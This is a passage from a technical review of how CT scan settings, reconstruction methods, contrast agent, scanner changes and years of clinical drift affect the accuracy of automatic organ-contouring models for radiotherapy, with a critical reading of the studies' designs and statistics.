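Huang and colleagues built 183 reconstructions from the raw data of 11 head and neck patients, six scanned on a Philips machine and five on a Siemens. They varied slice thickness from 0.6 to 10 mm, pixel size from 0.49 to 1.17 mm, and dose from 10% to 100% of the original. Their convolutional network and their atlas-based tool outlined 16 organs on every version. The researchers compared each outline with the one the same tool had produced at baseline settings (3 mm slices, 0.98 mm pixels and full dose), not with contours drawn by an expert.

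The scores therefore measure a contour's deviation from the baseline, not its accuracy. If thinner slices let the network find the true lower edge of a gland, the contour moves away from the baseline and the score falls, even though the contour has improved. Huang and colleagues warn about this, and the warning also applies to the iterative-reconstruction studies below.

Deviation does, however, limit how much the accuracy can have changed. The Jaccard distance between two outlines $A$ and $B$ is the share of their combined volume that they do not have in common:

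$$d(A,B) = 1 - \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|} = \frac{2\,(1-\mathrm{DSC})}{2-\mathrm{DSC}}.$$

It obeys the triangle inequality, as distances on a map do. For an expert's contour $y$, a baseline outline $f_0$ and a new outline $f_1$,

$$|\,d(f_1,y) - d(f_0,y)\,| \le d(f_1,f_0).$$

Suppose an organ's baseline outline has a DSC of 0.85 against the expert's outline, and the new outline has a DSC of 0.97 against the baseline outline. The new outline's DSC against the expert's must then lie between 0.81 and 0.89. High agreement between the baseline and new outlines therefore means that little has changed, but when agreement is low, the new outline could be either better or worse.

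### Slice thickness and pixel size

Huang and colleagues fitted straight lines to the DSC averaged over all organs. The table shows the change in DSC for each step away from the baseline, calculated from their slopes.

| Step away from baseline | Network | Atlas-based tool |
|---|---|---|
| Slices 1 mm thicker (above 3 mm) | -0.030 | -0.032 |
| Slices 1 mm thinner (below 3 mm) | -0.031 | -0.037 |
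| Pixels 0.1 mm smaller (below 0.98 mm) | -0.010 | -0.062 |

Slice thickness affected both tools in nearly the same way. Going from 4 to 10 mm slices lowered the network's DSC by about 0.18. The fits exclude the baseline scans, where each tool is compared with itself and scores exactly 1, so they don't include any drop in agreement that occurs as soon as the image changes at all. Contours of small organs, such as the lenses and cochleas, deviated more than those of large ones, as expected given how DSC depends on size.

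The losses were largest with slices thicker than 6 mm, which a radiotherapy department would be unlikely to use for the head and neck. Huang and colleagues cite guidelines that recommend slices of no more than 3 mm for this region, and their study found no reason for a stricter limit, although an unclear sentence in their abstract could be read as saying the opposite. Slices thinner than 3 mm also lowered the score. Part of this drop may come from the tools missing slices at the top and bottom of an organ, and part may reflect better contours, but the study design cannot separate the two.

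The two tools responded differently to changes in pixel size. Between 0.88 and 0.49 mm, the atlas-based tool's DSC fell by about 0.24 and the network's by about 0.04. Huang and colleagues tested only two pixel sizes above the baseline, too few to estimate a meaningful slope.

An experiment with expert contours found even less effect. Jin and colleagues reconstructed raw scan data from 20 breast cancer patients with slices of 1.5, 2, 4 and 5 mm instead of the usual 3 mm, and with fields of view of 300, 400 and 500 mm instead of 600 mm. They also tried seven other kernels. One physician had outlined nine parts of the heart: the four chambers, the four valves and a coronary artery. None of these changes in settings significantly affected the average DSC of any of the 19 models tested (all p > 0.42).

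Their design probably made the task easier than it would be in a clinic. They gave the model only a 200 mm cube from each scan, centred on the physician's contours. The model therefore never had to find the heart, whereas a clinic would have no manual contour to centre a cube on. The cube also fits inside the smallest field of view, so the experiment tested the effect of a small field's finer pixels but not of cutting off the patient's arms or skin at its edge. The resampling to 2 mm then removed much of the difference in pixel size. Finally, the score was an average over nine structures, so stable scores for the chambers could hide a lower score for the coronary artery.

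The agreement among 18 of the 19 models is also closer to one result than to 18 independent results, because they were all versions of one convolutional design trained on the same small pool of 60 patients. The versions differed in size, data augmentation and loss function (the measure of error that training tries to lower).

### Kernels and iterative reconstruction

The kernel result of Jin and colleagues comes from filtered images of the chest at one hospital. For the pelvis, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Different Adaptive Statistical Iterative Reconstruction-V and Convolution Kernel Parameters*, tested a commercial deep-learning product, AiContour, on 20 patients. They scanned each patient once on a GE scanner and reconstructed the data with filtered back-projection and with nine combinations of three kernels and three strengths of ASiR-V, GE's iterative method.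 The strength is a blending ratio: a 30% image is 30% iterative reconstruction and 70% filtered back-projection. The reference was again the model's own outline, this time on the filtered back-projection image. These are the average DSC values with the standard kernel:

| Structure | 30% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pelvic bone | 0.994 | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| Bowel bag (the space that holds the bowel loops) | 0.994 | 0.989 | 0.985 |
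| Bladder | 0.978 | 0.965 | 0.955 |
| Small bowel | 0.953 | 0.919 | 0.909 |

Agreement fell as the strength rose, and the difference between 30% and 90% was significant for all three soft-tissue structures with every kernel. The kernel mattered less. Most of the significant differences between kernels involved the softest one, which moved the outlines further from the reference than the other two did. For bone and the bowel bag, the Jaccard bound is tight enough to rule out a serious loss of accuracy in the average patient. The result for the small bowel is less certain, since its DSC fell to 0.68 at 90% strength in at least one patient.

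The averages hide how unevenly the patients were affected. The HD95 of the small bowel was 9.25 ± 29.76 mm (mean ± standard deviation) with the standard kernel at 30%, and 2.54 ± 3.74 mm with the sharper "Detail" kernel. One patient with an outline about 135 mm off would account for nearly the whole difference. The pattern is even clearer in the right femur, where the HD95 with the standard kernel, 4.05 ± 18.11 mm, is exactly what 19 patients at 0 mm and one at 81 mm would produce. (The femur's DSC has its outlier under a different kernel, so the published tables may contain a swapped row.) In these cases the change of reconstruction left nearly all the contours alone and moved one by several centimetres, which matters much more to a clinic than a fall of 0.01 in the average.

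Jiang and colleagues advise against high strengths, arguing that very smooth images make organ edges harder for the model to detect. That is plausible, but comparing the new contours with the model's own earlier outline can't show that they were worse. In an older study, a physician did judge contour quality. Miller, Mittelstaedt and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of CT reconstruction algorithm on auto‐segmentation performance*, reconstructed the raw data of 11 prostate cancer patients with filtered back-projection and nine settings of a Philips model-based iterative method. Their contouring software placed an atlas of tissue probabilities on the scan and then fitted a surface to the edges of each organ, rather than using a neural network.

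Agreement with the filtered back-projection outlines was higher for organs that stood out more clearly. The average DSC was above 0.98 for bone, 0.97 for the bladder, 0.94 for the prostate, 0.90 for the rectum and 0.87 for the seminal vesicles, the small glands behind the bladder. The rectum outline varied mainly at its ends. Its centre shifted along the body by up to 31 mm because the software was inconsistent about where the rectum started and stopped.

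The physician then graded 396 soft-tissue contours against the filtered back-projection versions without knowing which iterative setting had produced them. About 121 were better, 179 were equivalent, and 73 were worse or had become unacceptable. The other 23 were unacceptable with either method. In one of these cases, a very heavy patient, the software contoured the joint at the front of the pelvis as the prostate in both kinds of image. Where the soft-tissue contours differed in quality, iterative reconstruction improved them somewhat more often than it worsened them. The exact proportions are uncertain because one physician graded everything and nine contours of the same organ in the same patient are hardly independent. The published DSC values exclude all unacceptable contours, including four that failed only with iterative reconstruction.

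*Sensitivity of Auto-Segmentation to CT Reconstruction Algorithms* (Mittelstaedt, Klahr and colleagues, 2017), a conference abstract and forerunner of that study, tested similar software on a handful of prostate and head and neck cases. Agreement with the outlines from filtered back-projection was lower for smaller organs. The brainstem, eyes and parotid glands mostly kept a DSC above 0.90, but the optic nerves ranged from 0.59 to 0.89. The optic nerve outlines were also about 30% larger, while those of the swallowing muscles of the throat were about 20% smaller. A consistent change in size is more worrying than random scatter because it would shift the measured dose to that organ in the same direction across patients.

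### Noise and dose

Huang and colleagues found that dose had almost no effect on their network, whereas Jin and colleagues found that noise could ruin the performance of most of their networks. The two experiments added noise in very different ways.

Huang and colleagues used a validated simulation to add noise to five patients' raw measurements before reconstruction, which gives the noise a realistic texture. They simulated doses down to 10% of the original. The slope of DSC against dose was 0.000 for the network and 0.002 for the atlas-based tool. They describe the second slope as approximately zero too, but if it is per percentage point of dose, the atlas-based tool's DSC would fall by about 0.13 between 75% and 10%.

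Testing the network at 10% of the original dose was less demanding than it sounds, because the original scans used a high dose, between 48 and 61 mGy. A tenth of that is about 5 to 6 mGy, and the network's training scans went down to 5.8 mGy. Even the noisiest test images were therefore close in dose to some of the training scans. They were also made with iterative reconstruction, which suppresses part of the added noise. The result supports lowering the dose within the range of the training data, but it is weak evidence about noise beyond that range.

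A small disturbance can cause a large error because, when the network predicts an organ in several pieces, the software keeps only the largest. If noise opens a gap in the middle of a long organ, the software discards everything on the smaller side of the gap. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is why the largest surface distances in the dose test occurred in large organs rather than small ones.

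Jin and colleagues worked on finished images. They scaled each image to grey levels from 0 to 255 and replaced every voxel value $I$ with

$$\hat I = n \times \mathrm{Poisson}(I/n),$$

where $n$ sets the strength. The new value has the mean $I$ and the standard deviation $\sqrt{nI}$. At the highest strength, $n = 8$, a mid-grey voxel of 128 gets noise of 32 levels, an eighth of the full range. In the 400 HU window used earlier as an example, that would be 50 HU, about three times the noise produced by halving both dose and slice thickness. At this level the 18 convolutional networks lost between 0.07 and 0.41 in DSC. The one model with a transformer encoder showed no significant change (p = 0.99).

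The figures of 0.07 to 0.41 show that these networks can fail under noise, but they are a poor estimate of what a lower tube current would do. The noise in this test is unrealistically independent from voxel to voxel, like the noise in the nnU-Net augmentation recipe, and it increases with the voxel's own brightness. The kernel test also casts doubt on the estimate, because two of its sharp kernels, Br62 and Qr66, should also raise the noise considerably, yet neither caused a significant loss. However, sharp kernels add mostly fine-grained noise, which resampling to 2 mm partly averages away, so the networks may have received much less of it.

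All 18 were versions of one architecture, yet some lost six times as much as others. Choices such as the loss function, augmentation and network size, which a vendor may never publish, evidently had a large effect on noise tolerance.

Sensitivity to noise can also be tested by removing it. Im, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Denoising on Deep-Learning-Based Automatic Segmentation Framework for Breast Cancer Radiotherapy*, smoothed the planning CTs of 40 breast cancer patients before passing them to AccuContour, another commercial product. The filter preserved strong edges and reduced the noise. It also made the remaining noise coarser, halving its average spatial frequency in the liver. Two oncologists had independently drawn the reference contours. The liver's DSC improved slightly, the heart's got slightly worse, and the lungs, oesophagus and spinal cord showed no significant difference.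 Noise was apparently not what limited this model's accuracy on one scanner at an ordinary planning dose. The heart result also suggests that denoising can make an image look cleaner but the model's contours less accurate.

### Contrast agent

Contrast agent caused the largest drops in accuracy in any of these experiments. All 18 convolutional networks tested by Jin and colleagues scored lower on 20 patients with contrast than on 39 without, by 0.19 to 0.47 in DSC. A model that loses 0.4 on an organ has largely missed it, and touching up the contour is no longer enough. In the same group's earlier work, models trained without contrast fell below a DSC of 0.2 on contrast scans.

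The two groups contained different patients, so the comparison does not strictly isolate one setting. Iodine is still the likely cause, because one of the convolutional networks had a lower DSC the further the heart's brightness lay above the usual value. Jin and colleagues found a correlation of -0.95 across the two groups. The transformer's DSC fell by only 0.03, which was not significant (p = 0.20). It fell slightly more, by 0.04, on patients with unusual anatomy or non-metal implants.

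In a second breast cancer study, *Clinical feasibility of deep learning-based auto-segmentation* (2021), Chung, Chang and colleagues got very different results. They trained a U-Net-like network on 92 patients and tested it on ten patients scanned with contrast agent and nine scanned without. The full dataset had 61 scans with contrast and 50 without. A single expert had redrawn all the contours within a month, which kept the contouring practice consistent.

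| Organ | DSC with contrast | DSC without contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Heart | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Right lung | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Left lung | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Thyroid | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Oesophagus | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Spinal cord | 0.87 | 0.76 |

Even the heart, whose chambers change most in brightness, scored almost the same with and without contrast. The spinal cord was an odd exception, because iodine hardly brightens it. With so few patients and 13 structures compared, the gap may have nothing to do with contrast. Some lymph-node regions that doctors intend to treat differed in the opposite direction. The nodes above the collarbone, for instance, scored 0.67 with contrast and 0.80 without. Chung and colleagues saw no large difference overall, which is a fair summary for the organs at risk but less so for these regions.

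Much stronger evidence comes from patients scanned several times in one visit. In *Intra-Individual Reproducibility of Automated Abdominal Organ Segmentation*, Abel, Wasserthal and colleagues (2024) collected 1,252 examinations for suspected bleeding in the gut. Each included a scan without contrast, one in the arterial phase (when the iodine is mainly in the arteries) and one in the portal venous phase (when it has reached the organs). They ran TotalSegmentator on all three scans and compared the resulting volumes, having decided to call a volume reproducible if it differed by less than 5% between phases. Bones, muscles, the liver, pancreas, kidneys and most of the gut met this limit. The spleen, gallbladder, duodenum and tiny adrenal glands failed to meet it for at least one pair of phases.

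They also ran an nnU-Net trained on BTCV, a public collection of abdominal scans. Its volumes for nine abdominal organs changed by about 10.0% between contrast phases, compared with 6.5% for TotalSegmentator. In patients with free fluid or bleeding in the abdomen, the figures were 16.2% and 7.9%. TotalSegmentator is also an nnU-Net, so the type of network does not explain the gap. Its training set was larger and more varied, and deliberately included several contrast phases. For comparison, two radiologists who outlined the same 20 livers on the same images differed by 7.8% in volume, while TotalSegmentator's liver volumes in those patients differed by 4.1% between phases.

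Comparing volumes can miss changes in an outline, because an outline can shift sideways without changing size. Abel and colleagues used volume because patients breathe and move between phases, which rules out a clean overlap score. Part of the change in volume was real. When a radiologist corrected the outlines by hand in 30 examinations, the solid organs were still larger after the injection. The left kidney typically measured 142 ml without contrast and 147 ml in the venous phase. Injecting contrast can therefore slightly change the anatomy as well as the image, and so change the correct contour.

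### Deep-learning reconstruction, dual-energy and photon-counting CT

Departments are now buying scanners whose newest features have hardly been tested with contouring models. The most direct experiment on deep-learning reconstruction used a plastic test object. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Evaluation of Image Segmentation Using Dual-Energy Spectral CT Images*, trained a U-Net to outline a disc 25 mm wide that differs from its surroundings by only 6 HU. The training images came from a 10 mGy dual-energy scan with 50% ASiR-V. The test images came from a 5 mGy scan, reconstructed in six ways and at six virtual photon energies. The DSC values at 60 keV were:

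| Reconstruction at 5 mGy | DSC |
|---|---|
| Filtered back-projection | 0.75 |
| ASiR-V 50% (as in training) | 0.80 |
| ASiR-V 100% | 0.82 |
| Deep learning, low strength | 0.83 |
| Deep learning, medium strength | 0.85 |
| Deep learning, high strength | 0.86 |

The network did better on images made with deep-learning reconstruction, which were not in its training data, than on images made with the reconstruction method it was trained on. For an object this faint, lower noise seems to have helped more than a familiar texture. In the pelvic results of Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, more smoothing moved the outlines further from the reference. However, Li and colleagues scored outlines against the known disc, while Jiang and colleagues scored them against the model's own output.

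Noise does not explain the effect of photon energy. In the ASiR-V 50% images, the disc's contrast was 1.15 times the noise at 100 keV and 0.78 times at 60 keV, yet the network scored worst at 100 keV. The cause may be the brightness window, which doctors chose separately for each energy, or the training set, which had only eight images per energy. The test also relied on only three slices of one round object. A bladder or a parotid gland differs from the surrounding fat by more than 100 HU and has a shape the network can learn, so the ranking may not hold for patients.

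*Dual-energy CT for automatic organs-at-risk segmentation in brain-tumor patients* was an early patient study of atlas-based and deep-learning contouring on dual-energy CT. Its researchers knew of no previous study of either approach on such images.

There is even less evidence on photon-counting scanners. Bertini, Gabryś and colleagues (2025), in *First implementation of photon-counting dector computed tomography for optimizing segmentation*, scanned 12 head and neck patients with metal in or near the mouth on both a photon-counting and a conventional scanner. The study used no contouring model. Three physicians outlined the organs by hand on each image, and overall they agreed with one another about as well on the photon-counting images as on the conventional ones. Agreement on the photon-counting images was better for the oral cavity and, by DSC, worse for the mandible and the submandibular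 glands. The experiment changed several settings at once, as pixels shrank from about 1.4 mm to about 0.5 mm and the slices differed. The two scans also took place on different days.

Those results still matter for testing a model, because they suggest that a new scanner can change the reference contours as well as the model's. Bertini and colleagues cite one study of a U-Net on photon-counting images, by Baek and colleagues (2025), which reported better organ outlines but used abdominal phantoms, not patients. Researchers still need a controlled comparison of an existing clinical contouring model on photon-counting and conventional scans of the same patients.

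### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement is explained by whether a model's training scans included the change in question. The effects in this table for the head and neck network are deviations from the network's own baseline outline.

| Change | Model | Covered by training scans? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slices of 4 to 10 mm | Head and neck network | No (1 to 3 mm) | DSC falls 0.03 per mm |
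| Pixels of 0.49 to 1.17 mm | Head and neck network | Nearly all | DSC differences within 0.07 |
| Dose cut to 10% | Head and neck network | Nearly all | No measurable slope |
| Contrast agent | 18 convolutional heart networks | No | DSC falls 0.19 to 0.47 |
| Contrast agent | Breast planning network | Yes | DSC within 0.02 for five of six organs |
| Contrast phase | TotalSegmentator | Yes | Organ volumes change by about 6.5% |
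| Kernel, slice thickness, field of view | 19 heart networks | No | No significant change |
| Contrast agent | Heart transformer | No | DSC falls 0.03, not significant |

The idea fits the first six rows well but not the last two. The heart networks were trained on scans with one kernel, one slice thickness and one field of view, yet they tolerated other values. Resampling to 2 mm is the more likely explanation for that tolerance, but it cannot undo the change iodine makes to the average brightness of a whole heart chamber. Preprocessing therefore doesn't explain the transformer's result, which comes from a single model.

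If preprocessing matters this much, the same kernel change could be harmless for one product and harmful for another that works on a finer grid. TotalSegmentator, for example, resamples images to 1.5 mm in its standard mode and 3 mm in its fast mode, according to *Nationwide organ volume distributions and cross-sectional age-associated differences in abdominal CT*. A department could therefore change a model's sensitivity to the scanner just by switching modes in the software.

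Results also differ between studies because they test different organs. A study of femurs and a study of optic nerves could correctly reach opposite conclusions about the same reconstruction. Bone contours kept a DSC of about 0.97 or more in both pelvic studies, whatever the reconstruction, because bone differs from the surrounding tissue by hundreds of HU. The seminal vesicles, small bowel and optic nerves have faint or ambiguous borders, so a slight change in the image can shift their contours.

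Statistics may account for the remaining conflict, over slice thickness. To detect a difference between two separate groups of $n$ patients with 80% probability, the difference has to be about

$$\delta \approx 2.8\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of DSC between patients. With 20 patients in each group and a spread of 0.05, that is 0.044. Comparing each patient with their own baseline scan is far more sensitive. If the change varies between patients by only 0.01, 20 patients are enough to detect a difference of 0.006. If Jin and colleagues' analysis of variance treated their reconstructions as separate groups, it could easily have missed a loss of 0.03, which is what the slope of Huang and colleagues would predict for a move from 3 to 4 mm slices. At 5 mm the predicted loss is 0.06, only just above the limit, and some of that deviation need not be a loss of accuracy at all.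 The two findings on slice thickness are therefore compatible, and a p-value above 0.42 is no proof that thicker slices are harmless.

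## Evidence from different scanners and from years of use

The studies in this section compare different groups of patients, so the effect of the scanner is mixed with differences in anatomy, disease and contouring practice. Hospitals rarely scan the same person on an old and a new machine. Researchers therefore run a model on one group of patients from each scanner, or on patients from successive years, and compare the average scores. In the notation of the first section, the difference between two groups is roughly

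$$\Delta\mathrm{DSC} \approx \Delta_s + \Delta_z + \Delta_h + \text{chance},$$

with one term each for the scan settings, the anatomy and the clinicians' habits. The scores show only the total.

A 2026 study of tumours in the front of the chest, *A clinically applicable and generalizable deep learning model for anterior mediastinal tumors*, shows how comparing average scores between scanners can mislead. Its model had an average DSC of 0.81 on GE scanners and 0.89 on Canon scanners, but its DSC also rose from 0.77 for small tumours to 0.86 for large ones. If the patients on Canon scanners happened to have larger tumours, those scanners would look better than they are. Other changes can also hide a scanner's effect. If a new scanner lowers a model's DSC by 0.03 in the same year that clinicians adopt a guideline that happens to match the model's training contours, the average score may not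 change.

### One model on two scanners

Adamson, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of CT Scanner Acquisition and Reconstruction Methods*, trained a separate network for each of seven organs on scans of 140 children, all from one GE scanner with filtered back-projection. They tested the networks on scans of 20 other children from that scanner and 20 from a Siemens scanner that used iterative reconstruction. Both test groups had ten boys and ten girls, with an average age of about 13. The table gives the DSC and the mean surface distance, the average gap between the model's outline and the reference contour.

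| Organ | Mean surface distance, GE → Siemens | DSC, GE → Siemens |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreas | 2.58 → 2.78 mm | 0.74 → 0.73 |
| Left kidney | 0.66 → 0.84 mm | 0.97 → 0.96 |
| Right kidney | 0.66 → 1.33 mm | 0.97 → 0.93 |
| Stomach | 2.26 → 2.80 mm | 0.86 → 0.87 |
| Liver | 1.00 → 1.12 mm | 0.95 → 0.95 |
| Heart | 1.49 → 1.61 mm | not listed |
| Spleen | 0.85 → 1.60 mm | 0.96 → 0.93 |

(The conference abstract lists six pairs of DSC values for seven organs. The last pair fits the spleen best, but it could belong to the heart.)

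Adamson and colleagues found no significant difference in DSC and concluded that such models generalise to scanners and reconstruction methods missing from their training data. But the average surface distance error was larger on the Siemens scanner for all seven organs, doubling for the right kidney and nearly doubling for the spleen. The abstract reports no significance test for these distances. Some of the researchers also worked for Varian, which sells radiotherapy equipment.

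As with the slice-thickness results in the previous section, a non-significant difference does not show that two scanners are equivalent. For that, researchers have to decide beforehand on the largest difference they would accept, $\Delta$. They then have to show that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$. With $n$ patients per scanner and a spread of $\sigma$ between patients, the interval extends about

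$$1.7\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$$

to either side of the measured difference. For 20 patients per scanner and a spread of 0.05 in DSC, that is 0.027. Such a study could not establish equivalence within 0.02 even if the two averages came out identical. It would need about 107 patients per scanner to have an 80% chance of doing so, and only if there was truly no difference.

The Mann-Whitney test that Adamson and colleagues used can also miss a catastrophic failure. It ranks all the patients by score and checks whether one group tends to rank higher, so the worst score counts the same however bad it is. The kidney results suggest that this may have happened. Both kidneys appear in the same images with much the same noise and sharpness, so a general effect of the Siemens images should have changed their errors about equally. But the right kidney's error rose by 0.67 mm and the left's by 0.18 mm. If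 19 children had stayed at 0.66 mm, one child with an average error of 14 mm would account for the right kidney's entire increase. This is a guess, because the abstract gives no spread for the distances, but a clinic would want to know about such a failure.

Geng, Sui and colleagues (2024) studied an actual equipment change. Peking University Cancer Hospital put a Philips planning scanner into service at the end of 2022 while it was still using a Siemens one. They tested a commercial product, RT-Mind-AI, on 30 rectal cancer patients from each scanner, treated over overlapping months. The reference contours were the ones that clinicians had approved for treatment. Both scanners ran at 120 kV with 5 mm slices, and the pixels differed only slightly (1.27 and 1.17 mm). The Philips images looked smoother and less noisy, so the test mainly covered a change in image texture. The vendor's original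 model scored as follows:

| Organ | DSC, Siemens → Philips | HD95, Siemens → Philips |
|---|---|---|
| Bladder | 0.967 → 0.964 | 2.8 → 3.3 mm |
| Femoral heads | 0.956 → 0.972 | 2.2 → 1.9 mm |
| Small intestine | 0.838 → 0.806 | 8.3 → 11.6 mm |

Geng and colleagues conclude that the product is "highly robust to imaging equipment changes". Their results for the bladder and femoral heads fit this conclusion, but those for the small intestine contradict it. They tested for significant differences between the original model and a version that the hospital had fine-tuned on its own patients, but not between the two scanners. For the small intestine, a standard t-test on the published averages and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.08 for the fall in DSC and below 0.001 for the rise in HD95. The 95% interval for that rise is about 1.7 to 4.8 mm.

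The Philips scanner isn't necessarily the cause, because bowel loops move and fill differently in every patient, and clinicians disagree about how to outline them. Another reason for caution is that the femoral head contours improved on the new scanner. Even the fine-tuned version, which had learned from Siemens images, rose from 0.949 to 0.970. Unfamiliar images should not make a model more accurate. The smoother images may have had clearer edges, or different clinicians may have drawn the reference contours.

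In this hospital, contouring practice had a much larger effect than the scanner. The vendor's model drew the treatment target about 18% larger than the clinicians did on Siemens scans and 17% larger on Philips scans. Three of the researchers worked for the vendor.

*Deep Learning Auto-Segmentation Network for Pediatric Computed Tomography Data Sets*, another study of children, found that age affected accuracy far more than the scanner did. The researchers trained nnU-Net models to contour seven organs, using about 300 scans of adults, children or both for each model. In children under about two, the models trained only on adults had an average DSC below 0.5 for the bladder and spleen. Adding children's scans to the training data raised the average above 0.85 for every organ in every age group. The researchers found no significant difference between scanners. This result needs the same caution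 as the one from Adamson and colleagues, but the study would probably have detected a scanner effect close to the size of the age effect.

### Other hospitals and other kinds of imaging

The first section described how the head and neck model from University College London Hospitals was tested on 24 American scans. The later journal version of that study, *Clinically Applicable Segmentation of Head and Neck Anatomy for Radiotherapy* (Nikolov, Blackwell and colleagues, 2021), reports that the researchers left out every scan whose slices were not 2.5 mm thick, the thickness used in London. The good result on 19 of 21 organs therefore covers differences in manufacturer, protocol and image quality, but not in slice thickness, which had a clear effect in the experiments on single settings.

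Nikolov and colleagues also discuss the right lens and the brainstem, the two organs on which the model did worse than radiographers. In some American scans, the borders of the lens were so faint that the model outlined only part of it. They point out that CT shows no precise landmark for the upper and lower ends of the brainstem, so the reference contours may have varied. They add that the American patients had more advanced cancers. Of these three explanations, only poor image quality would count as an acquisition shift.

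*Anatomy-Change-Aware Bidirectional Selective State-Space Memory* (2026) reports that a model for contouring chest organs and targets performed only slightly worse at a second hospital. On 112 patients there, the average overlap, measured as the Jaccard index, fell from 0.932 to 0.908, equivalent to a fall in DSC from about 0.965 to 0.952. Overlap fell most for the trachea (4.4%) and rose by 1.1% for the treatment target. The air-filled trachea stands out on almost any CT, so a different convention about where its outline begins and ends is at least as likely a cause as the scanner.

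Contouring accuracy seems to vary least between scanner manufacturers for large structures with clear borders. In *FocusedON-BC*, a 2026 study of a model that measures muscle and fat on CT, the average DSC for muscle ranged from 0.971 on Philips scanners to 0.975 on Toshiba scanners. Muscle is much easier to contour than the small bowel or an optic nerve.

Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, tested whether a change of scanner reduces performance more for some kinds of imaging than for others. They took seven public collections of CT, MRI and X-ray images and split each one in two by manufacturer. They trained a network on each part and tested it on both. The networks classified images, for example by deciding whether a slice contained a tumour, and did no contouring. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that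 the network ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Imaging type | Collections | Average change in AUC on the other scanner |
|---|---|---|
| CT | 4 | -0.02 |
| X-ray | 1 | -0.067 |
| MRI | 2 | -0.097 |

Guo and colleagues attribute the small loss on CT to its more standardised acquisition. This is plausible because MRI lacks a Hounsfield scale, but the ranking is based on few results. Most of the MRI loss comes from one network trained on prostate scans from Siemens machines. Its AUC fell from 0.791 to 0.505 on other manufacturers' scans, which is no better than guessing. Without that network, the MRI average would be -0.034, close to the CT figure. The network trained on the other manufacturers' prostate scans lost only 0.035 on Siemens scans, so the loss also depended on which scans were used for training.

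The figure for CT does not apply directly to contouring, because a classifier can label a slice correctly using only a small part of it, whereas a contouring model has to label every voxel along a border correctly. Guo and colleagues suggest that contouring may be more susceptible. Splitting a collection by manufacturer can also split it by hospital and type of patient, so their averages include some population shift.

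### Images from the treatment room

The daily images used in adaptive radiotherapy can differ from a planning CT far more than two planning CTs differ from each other. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Deep Learning-Based Auto-Segmentation Results*, tested convolutional models on daily images of 60 patients. The images came from fan-beam CT (which works like an ordinary CT), cone-beam CT, and megavoltage CT, which uses a high-energy beam like the one for treatment and shows less contrast between soft tissues. The table gives the organ with the largest difference in each region.

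| Organ | Fan-beam | Cone-beam | Megavoltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel (DSC) | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Oesophagus (DSC) | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

A clinician would have to redraw a contour with a DSC of 0.18 from scratch. Unreliable reference contours may explain part of the drop, because people also struggle to see the oesophagus on cone-beam images. The bowel results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.23 on cone-beam images, so the contours for some patients were much better than average.

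Newer equipment may have closed most of this gap in the pelvis. Schmidt, Bajerski and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility of automated AI-based contouring and stable radiomic feature assessment*, tested HyperSight, a Varian cone-beam system with better soft-tissue contrast and more stable HU. Fifty prostate cancer patients each had a planning CT on a Philips scanner and a HyperSight scan before the first treatment session. A physician contoured seven structures by hand on both images, and the treatment machine's own software contoured them automatically.

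Agreement between the physician's and the software's contours, measured by DSC, was significantly lower on the cone-beam images only for the femoral heads and the penile bulb. HD95 did not differ significantly for any structure. The within-patient comparison is a strength, but none of the patients had metal hips. The software was also built to handle both kinds of image, so the result is weak evidence of how a planning-CT model would perform on cone-beam scans.

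The penile bulb result may also reflect variation between physicians more than the software's performance. When two physicians independently outlined ten patients, their contours of the penile bulb overlapped with a DSC of only 0.59, compared with 0.96 for the bladder. When experts disagree that much, a small change in the model's score can come from the reference contours. Schmidt and colleagues calculate that ten patients are enough to detect a difference between the two physicians only if it is about one standard deviation or larger.

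### Sixteen years of prostate patients in Texas

In *Performance Deterioration of Deep Learning Models after Clinical Deployment*, Wang, Dohopolski and colleagues (2022) studied how a model's accuracy changes as a clinic changes. They used the records of 1,328 men who had radiotherapy for prostate cancer at the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center between January 2006 and August 2022. They trained a U-Net on the patients from 2006 to 2011 and tested it, without further training, on the patients from 2012 to 2022.

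Despite the title, the deployment was simulated. The hospital did not treat anyone with the model's contours during those years, and the researchers ran it on archived scans afterwards. One advantage is that clinicians drew the reference contours without seeing the model's output, so it could not influence the contours it was scored against. But the simulation leaves out anything a vendor or department might have done during that time, such as updating the model or adjusting it after complaints.

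Individual scores jump around too much to show a trend, so Wang and colleagues smoothed them with an exponentially weighted moving average. After each patient $t$ with a DSC of $x_t$, the running value becomes

$$m_t = \lambda x_t + (1-\lambda)\,m_{t-1},$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly older patients lose their influence. They also compared whole periods with a rank test.

The model was most accurate at the start, from 2012 to 2014, for the prostate, rectum and bladder. After 2015 its accuracy fell notably for the prostate and rectum but stayed stable for the bladder. A general loss of image quality is an unlikely explanation, because the three organs lie next to one another on the same scans and it would have to affect two of them but not the third. However, the bladder is easier to contour, since urine against fat gives a clear border over much of its surface.

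A conference abstract from the same group, *An Initial Longitudinal Performance Analysis* (2022), puts numbers on the changes. It covers 907 patients up to 2021, with 149 for training and validation and 758 for testing. The researchers took the highest and lowest points of each organ's moving average and reported the gap between them:

| Organ | Gap in DSC |
|---|---|
| Prostate | 0.063 |
| Femoral heads | 0.056 |
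| Rectum | 0.032 |
| Bladder | 0.010 |

Organ size explains only part of the contrast between prostate and bladder. By the rule for spheres from the first section, 0.063 corresponds to an extra error of about 0.9 mm all round a 40 ml prostate, while 0.010 corresponds to about 0.2 mm for a 200 ml bladder.

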